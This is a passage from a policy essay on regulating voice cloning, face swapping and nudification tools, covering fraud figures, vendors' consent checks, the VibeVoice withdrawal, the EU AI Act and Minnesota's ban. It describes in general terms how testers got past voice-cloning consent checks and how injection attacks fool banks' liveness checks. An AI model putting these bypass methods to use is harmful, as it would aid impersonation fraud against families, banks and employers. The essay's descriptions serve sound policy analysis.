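| "Distress" calls from supposed relatives (FBI) | Just over $5 million | The closest figure to family voice-cloning fraud |

In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan cited the $893 million in letters to four voice-cloning companies, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. About 70 per cent of that sum came from investment scams, in which criminals use AI to write messages and fake celebrities' voices.

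The $5 million is surely too low. Victims can report a clone only if they realise they heard one, and a study that the FTC cites found that only 4.8 per cent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. If the same share applied here, $5 million in reports would mean about $100 million in losses, though people who lose a lot are probably more likely to complain. Cloning fraud against families is a real and probably growing crime, but nobody can show that it accounts for more than a small part of impostor fraud.

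### What companies check before they clone a voice

The obvious safeguard is to confirm that the speaker has consented. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* reported that four of six popular products lacked basic protections. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked customers to tick a box confirming that they had permission, according to NBC Miami. Resemble AI required a live recording but accepted audio that the testers played from a computer. Descript did best by requiring the speaker to read out a specific statement of consent. Four of the companies, including Descript, required only a name and an email address to open an account, according to Claburn in The Register.

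Some products have since added checks that don't work. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (July 2026), which law students prepared for regulators, describes a new test of Speechify. The service now displays a script for the speaker to read, but the testers found that it also accepted recordings of any other words, as well as uploaded files. They cloned Joe Biden's voice from one of his speeches and used it to recreate the New Hampshire message. They used other voices on the service to generate a plea from a frightened grandchild who needed $5,000 for bail. The Consumer Federation of America is campaigning against the company, but anyone with an account can repeat its tests.

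A serious check would show the customer a new random sentence, record her reading it and use speech recognition to confirm the words. It would then compare the embeddings of that recording and the sample she wants to clone. Services already have the software for these steps. Someone could defeat the check with a clone from another service, but he would then have little to gain from making a second one.

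Patients who have already lost their speech can't read out a sentence, so a law that required spoken consent from everyone would exclude the people with the best reason to use voice cloning. They need another way to prove who they are, such as a video call with a speech therapist.

### Models that companies withheld or withdrew

Two large companies decided that their voice cloning models were too risky to release widely. In March 2024 OpenAI announced Voice Engine, which copied a voice from a 15-second sample, and gave it only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent. One partner used it to restore the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour from a video she had recorded for a school project. A few months later Microsoft published a paper on VALL-E 2 but kept the model private. Withholding a model works only while competitors do the same, and ElevenLabs was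 already selling voice cloning to the public.

Microsoft then released a different speech model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. It can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. By 5 September Microsoft had removed the code because people were using it "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", according to the project's public page, *VibeVoice* (2025). Microsoft (2025) wrote in an earlier version of that notice that it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". The later version omits that condition.

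Microsoft removed the code too late to stop it from spreading. Users had set up a backup by 4 September, and others reposted the larger version of the model. The backup's maintainers later added fine-tuning, which let people adapt the model to a new voice. In May 2026, Microsoft's page still linked to the weights of the smaller version, and only the online demonstration was disabled. Removing the code probably deterred some casual users but did little else, as tends to happen once weights are public.

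In December 2025 Microsoft released a compact version that starts speaking within about 300 milliseconds and has a set of ready-made voices. A developer can create a safeguard that can partly survive publication by releasing the speech generator with a selection of ready-made voice embeddings and keeping the encoder that creates them private. Users can then choose among the supplied voices but can't easily turn a recording of a stranger into a new one. An expert could train a replacement encoder, so this safeguard, like most others on open models, mainly stops people who lack skill or patience.

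### Rules that leave the tool lawful

In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden call, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a law on automated calls. Callers may use them only in an emergency or with the recipient's prior consent, and state attorneys general can act against violators, as Roth reported for The Verge. The ruling restricts cloned voices in phone calls but leaves cloning software lawful. This suits mass political calls, because regulators can find and fine phone companies. It does much less against a criminal abroad who calls one grandmother or sends her a voice message through a chat app.

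The AI Fraud Accountability Act, a bill now before Congress, would instead punish anyone who uses a digital impersonation with intent to defraud. Offenders would face up to three years in prison, even if they are outside the United States. This use ban would help prosecutors more than victims, since taking money by deception is already a crime almost everywhere.

Other proposals would make suppliers responsible. In *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down*, Consumer Reports asks the FTC to investigate companies that facilitate cloning scams and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. When the FTC proposed that rule in 2024, it considered covering firms that know, or have reason to know, that customers are using their products for impersonation.

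The FTC may not need a new rule. It can already act against a practice that causes consumers substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid, if the practice's benefits don't outweigh that harm. The Consumer Federation of America argues that cloning without a real consent check meets this test, and that the American law protecting websites from liability for what users post does not apply because Speechify generates the audio itself. The FTC has pursued scammers' suppliers before. In 2025 the payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million over claims that it had handled payments for foreign tech-support scammers. The FTC concedes that the risk of a civil case will not always deter foreign criminals, so it makes sense to pursue the companies they depend on.

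The NO FAKES Act would take a third approach by giving everyone a federal right to control AI copies of their voice and likeness. According to the 5 Calls campaign page *Support the NO FAKES Act to Regulate AI Replicas*, the bill would let people demand the prompt removal of a copy and would make platforms and services liable. This would help a singer whose clone is on a streaming site, but it would hardly help a victim of phone fraud, because there is nothing to take down after the call.

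A legal duty to verify consent would apply earliest, before the clone exists. Consumer Reports asks companies to adopt a technical check for consent, and Hassan asked in letters whether they have one. Two of the six companies in the 2025 test had already tried to build such a check, which suggests the cost isn't prohibitive.

### The case for a ban with licences

A ban would go further and forbid anyone to supply a system that reproduces a real person's voice from a recording. Its supporters could argue that families recognise each other by voice on the phone, that most listeners can't spot a good copy, and that companies have had years to check consent and mostly haven't. Narrators could switch to invented voices. The state would license hospitals and speech therapists to record, store and restore patients' voices, much as Britain plans to let selected organisations hold illegal image generators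 for testing. Dubbing studios could also apply for licences.

Licensing answers the objection about patients only if they can get access quickly. Some people with motor neurone disease lose their speech within months of diagnosis, and could do so while still on a waiting list. Licensing also doesn't help the podcaster who wants to correct a date, and small studios might not bother to apply.

Suppose, for illustration, that voice cloning does 100 units of harm and gives honest users 100 units of value. A ban stops 60 per cent of the harm, and running the licensing system for exceptions costs the equivalent of 10 units. Compulsory consent checks stop 30 per cent of the harm and reduce the value to honest users by 5 units. The ban then does better only if the licences preserve more than three-quarters of the value to honest users. A scheme that licensed only patients would fall far short of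 that, because most customers are not patients.

The case for a ban is also weak on the other conditions. Fraud can ruin a pensioner, but a family code word offers some protection, and a bank can sometimes stop the transfer. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze 58 per cent of the $1.16 billion in the 3,900 fraudulent transfers it acted on. Victims had reported most of those cases quickly, so the rate for fraud in general is surely lower.

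Safeguards have failed so far mainly because companies barely tried them. In 2025, Descript's spoken consent statement was a better safeguard than a ticked box, and other companies could have copied it. As with Grok, the evidence supports making safeguards compulsory before resorting to a ban.

"Reproducing a real person's voice" is a clear enough definition of voice cloning, but a ban is hard to scope because the ability is a small addition to ordinary speech software. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) describes adding it to general sound and video generators with one extra layer, whose weights start at zero so that it has no effect until it is trained. A ban on finished cloning products would miss an add-on like this, while a ban on everything that could be adapted would cover much of the speech industry. A narrower offence,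 modelled on the British one for nudification tools, could still catch a seller who advertises voice clones as a way to fool people's relatives.

The ban would also reduce misuse less than a ban on undressing apps, because phone fraud is often organised and seldom impulsive. The FBI describes call centres in India and guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Their operators can download a copy of VibeVoice or go back to imitating a crying grandson themselves, as they did before cloning existed.

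Lawmakers should therefore require consent checks and make suppliers liable for leaving them out. Licensing is still worth keeping as an exception to the spoken check. A licensed speech therapist could confirm that a patient who can no longer speak wants her voice cloned, and the cloning service could accept that confirmation instead.

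## Face swapping

Face-swapping software puts one person's face on another person's head and keeps the second person's pose, expression, hair and lighting. Film studios use it on actors who have agreed. Fraudsters use it to impersonate people's bosses, and its first notorious users, on Reddit in 2017, put celebrities into pornography. Some patients need voice cloning to copy a particular real voice, but most honest uses of face swapping work just as well with a consenting person's face or an invented one. A ban on copying people's faces without their consent would therefore do little harm to honest users, though it is much less certain that it would stop the fraud.

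### From thousands of photographs to one

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, describe the original method, which works for one pair of people at a time. Call them Anna and Ben. An encoder E compresses a picture of either of them into a short code. One decoder, D_A, turns codes back into pictures of Anna, and another, D_B, turns them back into pictures of Ben. Training makes two errors as small as possible:

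‖x − D_A(E(x))‖ for pictures x of Anna

‖x − D_B(E(x))‖ for pictures x of Ben

Because both people share the encoder, its codes come to describe what their pictures have in common, such as the tilt of a head or a smile. What is particular to each face ends up in that person's decoder. To put Anna's face on Ben, the user feeds a picture of Ben through the encoder and then through the wrong decoder:

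swap = D_A(E(picture of Ben))

If Ben is smiling and looking left, the result is Anna smiling and looking left, since D_A can draw nobody else.

Adding a third person requires training the model again. According to *FSGAN* (2019), methods of this kind typically needed thousands of face images to give reasonable results. The user also needed a good graphics card and had to know when to stop the training. Ding and colleagues describe the early output as uneven in quality. Film stars were easy targets because the internet has so many pictures of them, while someone with only a dozen photos was fairly safe.

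The newer method removes that protection. The developer trains a single model on many people. A face-recognition network reduces a photograph to an embedding, and the generator receives this embedding together with the picture to alter. Training penalises the generator when the face in the result does not match the embedding, or when the pose, expression or background has changed. The finished model can then swap faces that were not in its training data. *FSGAN* was an early system that needed no training on the particular people, and *One Shot Face Swapping on Megapixels* (2021) needed only one image of each person.

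The developer of a face-swapping tool now does all the hard work, and does it only once. In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a colleague with no image manipulation experience had built a live fake face for video calls in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer.

The most realistic face swappers are diffusion models, which are slow because they need many passes through the network for each picture. *ALADDIN* (2026), from Constructor University in Bremen and the identity-check company Sumsub, cuts this to one pass and matches the best slow model, which needs 28. Less realistic one-pass models already made live swapping possible, but its quality is now catching up with that of edited film. *ALADDIN* also found that the usual tests favour models trained with the same face-recognition network that scores them, so published claims about likeness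 deserve some caution.

### Whose face the honest uses need

The standard example of a good use is *Welcome to Chechnya*, David France's 2020 documentary about gay people escaping persecution. His team replaced the faces of more than twenty people in danger with those of volunteers, so viewers could still see fear and relief that a blur would have hidden. The volunteers had to be filmed from several angles because the software of the time needed many images of each face. With a model that needs only one photo, a director could use invented faces instead, and no volunteer would risk being mistaken for one of the fugitives.

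Invented faces are better than real people's faces for privacy-preserving data, because using a real person's face as the replacement moves the privacy problem to that person. A hospital that wants to share videos of patients' movements, or a carmaker with footage of pedestrians, can replace every face with an invented one and keep the gaze and expression that researchers need.

Film work needs particular faces, since a stunt double has to look like the star and an actor playing her younger self has to look as she did then. Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*, a commentary on a new law in Cyprus, describes a growing trade in authorised replicas, in which studios recreate ageing or dead actors and brands license famous faces. Studios already sign contracts with the people concerned, so requiring proof of consent would add little to their work. Dead actors are the exception,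 since only their heirs can consent.

Dubbing needs the actor's own face too. In 2025, US cinemas showed the Swedish film *Watch the Skies* with the actors' mouths altered to fit English dialogue. Li and colleagues would class this as face reenactment, which moves a face according to somebody else's expressions but keeps its identity, rather than as face swapping.

| Use | Whose face it needs | Would an invented face do? |
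|---|---|---|
| Protecting witnesses in documentaries | Anyone's | Yes |
| Privacy-preserving data | Anyone's | Yes, and it is better |
| Stunts, de-ageing, dubbing | The actor's | No, but the actor can consent |
| Putting oneself in a film clip for fun | The user's | No, but the user can consent |
| Satire of a politician | The politician's | No, and the politician may refuse |

Satire is the only legitimate use of face swapping that depends on copying a living person without their consent. A drawn caricature can partly replace a face swap, but a comedian who wants to show a minister singing with his real face would lose something.

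### Video calls, identity checks and elections

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer in London. The employee suspected fraud but then joined a video call and recognized the faces and voices of several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake, and the employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million, about $25 million.

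Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters in the Arup case had prepared their videos in advance from existing footage and added cloned voices. The fake colleagues gave orders but did not really converse. If the police were right, a ban on live face swapping would not have covered this fraud, though people often cite it as a reason for one. Requiring staff to call back on a known number before paying would probably have stopped it.

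The method has spread. In March 2025 a finance director in Singapore paid out $499,000 after a Zoom call with fake versions of the company's executives. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, and the police recovered the first payment. National totals are harder to find. Businesses reported $30 million in AI-related payment fraud to the FBI for 2025, which is only a little more than Arup alone lost, and that figure includes fraud by email and cloned voice. Video fraud against companies is therefore either still rare or underreported, and it may well be both, since firms that have paid a fake director have good reason to keep quiet.

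Identity checks are a natural target for face swapping. A bank that opens accounts online typically compares a customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity card, then asks the customer to turn their head or blink to show that a live person is present. A fraudster using a face swap can turn his own head, and the fake face turns with it. Software feeds the altered video to the bank's app as if it came from the camera, a technique called an injection attack. Hong Kong police described a case from 2023 in which criminals used eight lost identity cards for 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations, and deepfakes fooled the facial recognition at least 20 times.

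Entrust, another seller of identity checks, reported in late 2025 that one in five attempts at biometric fraud used deepfakes. The company benefits from alarm about deepfakes and can count only the attempts it noticed, so the figure shows that criminals are trying this but reveals little about how often they succeed. Banks can respond by checking that the video comes from the phone's camera, or by reading the chip in a passport, which a swapped face doesn't affect.

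Political fakes can usually be made without a face swap. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. It drew about 30,000 views on Facebook before Meta removed it, and she won easily. Somebody can make such a video by altering the mouth and voice in genuine footage or by generating the whole scene from a text prompt, and a ban on face swapping would cover neither method.

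### Consent checks, marks and detectors

Consumer video apps have shown that it is practical to verify people before their faces are used. When OpenAI launched its Sora app in September 2025, anyone who wanted to appear in its videos had to film themselves saying some numbers and turning their head. They could then choose who could use their likeness and withdraw permission later. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, said it had beaten the check within a day using public footage of well-known people. The app also allowed the likenesses of dead celebrities, but OpenAI blocked Martin Luther King Jr.'s at his estate's request after a wave of insulting videos of him.

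A check like Sora's still stops the casual user who has only a single photograph of a classmate, by far the most common kind. It gives the least protection to people with hours of footage online, but a provider can recognise many of them and refuse requests to use their faces.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act also requires AI-generated images, video, sound and text to be marked. The law firm Paul Weiss explains that the voluntary code of practice asks for two techniques together, such as signed metadata (a tamper-evident record attached to the file) and an invisible watermark, because no single technique meets the Act's standard. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. Signatories must also offer a public detector, in principle free of charge, and their watermark detectors must work together by 2 February 2027. Until then, a journalist checking a suspicious clip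 may have to try several companies' detectors.

The marking duty in Article 50 covers AI systems but not models on their own, so someone who publishes only a file of weights has no duty to mark anything. It also exempts standard editing that doesn't substantially alter the input, though replacing a face surely does. Fraudsters pick tools that add no marks, and even a marked fake of a chief financial officer could reach the accounts department without a warning, because Article 50 doesn't require the company that carries the video call to look for marks.

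A mark also doesn't show whether the person depicted consented. A film that makes an actress look thirty years younger with her agreement carries the same mark as a malicious fake of her.

Article 50(4) also requires a deployer who uses a system to make a deepfake to add a visible or audible label. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that evidently artistic or satirical works face a lighter requirement, and that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A teenager who fakes a video of his teacher is probably not a deployer, in which case he need not label it.

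When a fake has no mark, the only technical option is forensic detection, which means looking for traces of the generator in the picture itself. The code leaves this optional because, as Paul Weiss reports, the available tools don't yet meet the Act's quality requirements. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) supports this assessment. It tested leading open-source detectors on fakes and genuine material that people had come across on social media in 2024. The detectors' scores on a standard measure of accuracy were 50 per cent lower for video, 48 per cent lower for audio and 45 per cent lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial tools did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts.

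A far better detector would still raise mostly false alarms wherever fakes are rare. If p is the share of fakes, d the share of fakes it catches and f the share of genuine videos it wrongly flags, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

p·d ÷ (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

A bank might have 100,000 applicants, of whom 100 are fake. A detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of genuine customers would raise 90 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones, so about 4 per cent of its alarms would be right. The bank can accept this if flagged customers only have to visit a branch. At these rates, a platform that deleted every flagged video would mostly delete real ones.

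### The campaigns to ban deepfakes

In February 2024, AI researchers, industry figures and campaigners signed an open letter titled "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain". Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024) counted more than 850 signatories within days. The letter called for laws that would criminalize all deepfake child abuse material, including pictures of fictional children, penalize anyone who knowingly creates or helps to spread harmful deepfakes, and require developers to prevent their products from making them.

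ControlAI, a British campaign group, proposed similar rules in *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024). The paper defines a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video, made without consent, that a reasonable person would mistake for real. It excludes satire, memes and parody. ControlAI would make it a crime to create or spread deepfakes, let victims sue, and hold model developers, service providers and suppliers of computing power liable. Developers would have to show that they had taken measures to prevent deepfakes.

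The campaigners' proposed "ban" would prohibit individuals from making deepfakes and require companies to have safeguards, but it would not ban the capability itself. This is roughly how the EU treats general image editors. The campaigners' definition of a deepfake covers only fakes made without consent, so a studio could still swap its actors' faces, and so could the software company that serves it. This narrow definition strengthens the campaign but makes its polls hard to interpret. ControlAI cites support for a deepfake ban of 86 per cent in the UK, 82 in Spain, 77 in France and 74 in Italy, but few people would oppose a ban on realistic fakes of people who never agreed to them.

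The breadth of the liability is a harder problem. A cloud company that rents out processors can't tell whether a customer's program is swapping faces without inspecting every customer's work. Liability makes sense for the firm that runs a face-swapping service, but the case for it gets weaker the less directly a company is involved.

ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* reports that 64 British legislators backed its policy, and the group now lists it as a past campaign. Lawmakers have since adopted parts of the policy for sexual images and for children. For other deepfakes, the most discussed idea in Europe has been to give people a right over their own likeness.

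### A right over one's own face

Denmark's proposal began with an agreement among most parties in parliament on 26 June 2025. The Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* adds a section 73a, which prohibits publicly sharing realistic digital imitations of a person's physical characteristics, such as appearance or voice, without that person's consent. The protection lasts until 50 years after death and covers foreigners as well as Danes. A separate section protects performances, so a singer could object to an imitation of her act.

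The law would work mainly by getting imitations removed. Once an imitation is illegal, a victim can report it to a platform, which must deal with illegal content under the Digital Services Act. The draft amends the copyright act's list of punishable offences to exclude section 73a. According to the law firm Stones Law, the political agreement included no specific right to compensation and left that to Denmark's general civil rules. Danish criminal law already punishes some of the worst cases, including improperly manipulating somebody's appearance and disclosing the result, with up to six months in prison.

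The draft set a starting date of 1 July 2026, but no law had passed by then. The government introduced the bill only on 8 October, and it still needed parliamentary approval at that point, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She has a personal stake in the bill because someone once turned a picture of her into a video without asking.

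In March 2026, Cyprus became the first EU country to legislate against deepfakes through copyright. Its parliament passed a law similar to Denmark's before Denmark passed its own, without public consultation or debate. Unlike Denmark's, the Cypriot law includes criminal sanctions. IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) contrasts the copyright approach with that of France, which made it a crime to spread AI-generated images or speech of a person without consent unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such.

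Both countries exempt satire unless it amounts to misinformation that seriously threatens other people's rights or interests. The legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz objects to the whole framework. He argues that copyright exists so that people can trade rights, so a copyright in one's face turns deepfakes into "a new licensing opportunity". Wolters Kluwer's commentary gives the example of a young actor desperate for a part, who may permanently sign away the right to generate performances by him. These objections don't rule out the idea, because a legislature could forbid permanent transfers, but the Cypriot law does not forbid them.

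A likeness right is a use ban that applies only once a fake is published. It would help Connolly and Stampe, who could have a video taken down without proving that it was defamatory. It wouldn't help Arup or a bank that receives a fake selfie, because neither a call to one employee nor a selfie sent to a bank is available to the public.

### Requiring proof of consent for every swapped face

A rule on the tools could apply earlier. For example, a law could forbid anyone to supply software that puts a real, identifiable person's face on somebody else, unless the supplier has proof of consent from the person whose face is used.

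Software can't tell whether a face belongs to a real person, because an invented face can look as real as a photograph and no database contains everybody. The supplier can avoid this problem by offering a menu of faces it has generated itself and treating every uploaded face as real. An upload would then need a live check against the person in the photograph or, for a studio, a contract. A film-maker who needs to protect witnesses could choose faces from the menu, and a man who wants to see himself as James Bond could complete the live check on his phone in about a minute.

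Honest users would lose very little under such a rule, apart from satirists, who would need an exception or other means. But face swapping is hard to separate from general image editing. A general editor given a photograph of the nurse and told to put her on a stage produces the same result without swapping anything. A law that covered every tool able to depict a recognisable person would also demand proof of consent from someone brightening a picture of his late grandmother. The strict rule therefore suits services built for swapping faces, and general editors need the looser duty to prevent foreseeable abuse.

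The consent rule prevents almost as much harm as a total ban on face swapping. It stops the boy who wants to put his teacher in a humiliating video, because the teacher won't sit for the check. Neither the rule nor a ban would stop a fraud gang that runs its own copy of public code. A ban would also end valuable uses, including those in film and witness protection. Against organised fraud, calling back before a payment and checking passport chips do more than any rule on the software.

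An outright ban does fit sellers whose product is deception. Haotian AI, a Chinese-language service, advertised live face swaps for video calls on Telegram, and in early 2026 *WIRED* linked it to romance scams, in which fraudsters court lonely people online and then ask for money. A consent check would ruin that business, as it would an undressing site, because customers are paying to use the faces of people who don't know about it.

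## Free expression, research and other rights-based objections

A ban can meet all five conditions and still violate somebody's rights. People who believe in a right to speak or do research think benefits elsewhere can outweigh it only within limits, if at all. American courts are now considering a challenge to one such ban, in Minnesota.

### How American law treats tools for making speech

The free speech case against banning a tool has four premises:

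1. People use image generators for lawful expression, including some pictures of real people partly or wholly undressed.
2. A law that takes away a means of expression restricts the expression itself.
3. A state may do that only if a narrower law would not work.
4. Narrower laws exist, because a state can punish people who share a fake without consent.

The second premise is well supported. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although the tax did not depend on what they printed. Software is a harder case, because a program performs tasks as well as expressing ideas.

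American courts considered whether software counts as expression in disputes over encryption and copy protection. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a government licence first. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was expression, and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place. In 2000 another appeals court also held that source code was expression, in a case brought by Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. It added that judges should also consider what a program does.

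In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), Eric Corley's hacker magazine had published a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against publishing it, because the law targeted the program's function rather than the information it conveyed. On this reasoning, a state could regulate model weights fairly easily, since people don't read them to learn ideas. But an image generator's function is to make pictures, which are also speech, and *Corley* does not settle how much that matters.

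In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision banning images that merely appeared to show children in sexual conduct. Congress may ban photographs of child abuse because making them requires abusing a child, but an invented image, the Court said, "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government had argued that convincing fakes make it harder to prosecute people for real photographs, but the Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. American prosecutors have therefore had to rely mainly on obscenity law against invented images, and it covers a narrower range of them.

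*Ashcroft* is much less help to sellers of undressing apps. The Court did not rule on a separate, unchallenged provision covering altered pictures of real children, but it remarked that such pictures affect those children's interests. Nudified photographs also harm the real people they show.

If a law restricts speech because of its content, a court applies strict scrutiny, and the state must show that the law is the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim. A content-neutral law gets intermediate scrutiny. The state must then show that the law serves a substantial interest that would be achieved less well without it, and that it doesn't burden much more speech than necessary. Laws often fail strict scrutiny and often pass intermediate scrutiny.

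### Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's law is the first in the United States to ban nudification tools. MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* describes it as a shift from prohibiting harmful conduct to targeting the technology behind it. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who controls a website or program from letting users nudify a picture of an identifiable person with it, and prohibits anyone from advertising such a service. Nudifying means adding an intimate part not shown in the original picture, so realistically that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to that individual. Each unlawful access, download or use can cost the owner up to $500,000, and the person depicted can sue for up to three times their actual losses.

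The law is stricter than the European and British ones. It has no exception for consent and no defence for a company with good safeguards. It exempts only tools that require "technical skill", meaning that users must apply substantial skill and judgement of their own in shaping the result. Retouching a photo by hand in Photoshop qualifies and typing a few words presumably doesn't, but the law is unclear about how much work in between would be enough.

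Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on Minnesota's AI nudification ban opposed it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), a statement from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. xAI sued a few days before the ban took effect on 1 August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department then filed a statement that the ban went further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry, though it took no side on whether to suspend the ban.

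On 4 September, District Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law during the lawsuit, finding that xAI had waited too long to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Five days later he refused to suspend it during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026). The federal appeals court in St Louis suspended it on 2 October (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026) in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). None of these decisions settles whether the ban is constitutional.

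### Whether the Minnesota ban should survive

In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office first argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because its image tool, Grok Imagine, is a product and the users are the speakers. It also argues that xAI can't defend the rights of users who want to undress people, because xAI forbids them to do so and has sued some of them. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) takes the opposite view of AI output in general, but a federal court in Florida refused a chatbot company's request to dismiss a lawsuit on free speech grounds. This dispute matters less because a user who wants to make a lawful picture could bring the claim even if xAI can't.

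The more important dispute is whether the law is content-based. Minnesota argues that its law regulates a feature of a tool, like the law in *Corley*. It also cites a 2024 ruling that compared selling software that breaks digital locks to selling lock picks for bookstores. But a lock pick works whatever the books are about, while Minnesota's law applies only if the picture shows certain body parts, so someone has to look at the picture to know whether the company broke the law. Minnesota replies that a law can require looking at content and still be neutral, and that its law targets abuse, not ideas. A court could accept that, but it could easily apply strict scrutiny instead.

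A ban could survive strict scrutiny. In 2020 the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing real intimate images without consent under that test. xAI doesn't seriously dispute that the state also has good reason to stop fake ones. It argues that narrower laws, the state's deepfake law and the federal Take It Down Act, already do this. The state replies convincingly that those laws help only after somebody finds the image, and that more than half of victims don't know who made it. So the fourth premise fails if the only alternative is a law against sharing.

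The objection succeeds against the lack of a consent exception. Minnesota argues that a willing adult loses nothing because she can take a nude photograph. A photograph doesn't help a woman who wants a portrait without a surgical scar, and a law that let her make one after a strict identity check would protect other people almost as well as a ban.

The definition of an intimate part is also a problem, because it includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast. xAI gives the example of a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The attorney general says that satire is exempt because the law covers only pictures that viewers find believable, but viewers can see that a picture of a governor in a boxing ring is a joke and still assume that the chest is his. The attorney general also reads the law as covering a fake that puts a fully dressed man in swimming briefs. The EU's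 ban does not cover such a picture.

xAI has asked the court to strike down the whole law, and for that it must show that the unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with the legitimate ones. It has given no count of the lawful pictures the ban would block. By its own account it suspended 50,000 Grok Imagine accounts in 2026 and made 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. The state presents these figures as proof of how much abuse the tool produces, though they are also evidence that xAI looks for it.

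The appeal may be decided on the question of fault. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects it to clarify what state of mind makes an AI company liable. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar question in *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles rule punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court struck it down because a careful bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and his customers would lose access to lawful ones. An AI company that is liable for every picture, regardless of fault, has the same incentive to withhold lawful material. A ban limited to fakes made without consent, with a defence for companies that took all reasonable steps, would be much easier to uphold.

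Court rulings are hard to predict, though. Courts have blocked California's law on election deepfakes but have so far left Minnesota's in force, according to the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*.

### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that have a clear legal basis, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and are "necessary in a democratic society". European judges take that phrase to mean that a restriction must answer a pressing social need and be proportionate. They don't first sort laws by whether they target content. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a similar test, which the Court of Justice would apply to the AI Act's ban.

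The larger difference is that the person in the picture also has a right. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, and a state can violate it by doing too little to protect it. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), a man had hidden a camera in a bathroom to film his 14-year-old stepdaughter naked. Her mother destroyed the film straight away, and the Swedish courts acquitted him because secret filming was not a crime in itself. The European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had failed to protect the girl.

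An undressing app has little chance under this test, because its seller has hardly any expression to weigh against the ban. Satire of politicians would get strong protection, because the European court gives most weight to speech on matters of public interest. The EU ban also interferes less than Minnesota's, because it allows consensual use and general tools with adequate safeguards.

### Vague duties and excessive blocking

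Minnesota's penalty shows how far a cautious company might go in refusing lawful requests. Suppose that a company earns two cents from a picture and that p is the probability that a request will produce a prohibited one. If the company had to pay the full penalty every time, it would lose money by accepting a request whenever

p × $500,000 > $0.02

This means refusing any request with more than a one in 25 million chance of going wrong. Even if the state pursued only one violation in a thousand, the limit would be one in 25,000, and few requests to retouch a beach photograph are that safe.

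The EU avoids part of this problem because a provider with "reasonable and adequate" safeguards isn't liable for the occasional fake that gets through, but the provider still has to guess what is adequate. In March 2026, two staff members of the digital rights group Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe objected in Tech Policy Press that the proposals for the ban gave too little detail on which measures would be enough. They wanted providers to explain how their safeguards work and how effective they expect them to be, in a form independent technologists could check. The final regulation added a list of possible measures but set no required level of performance.

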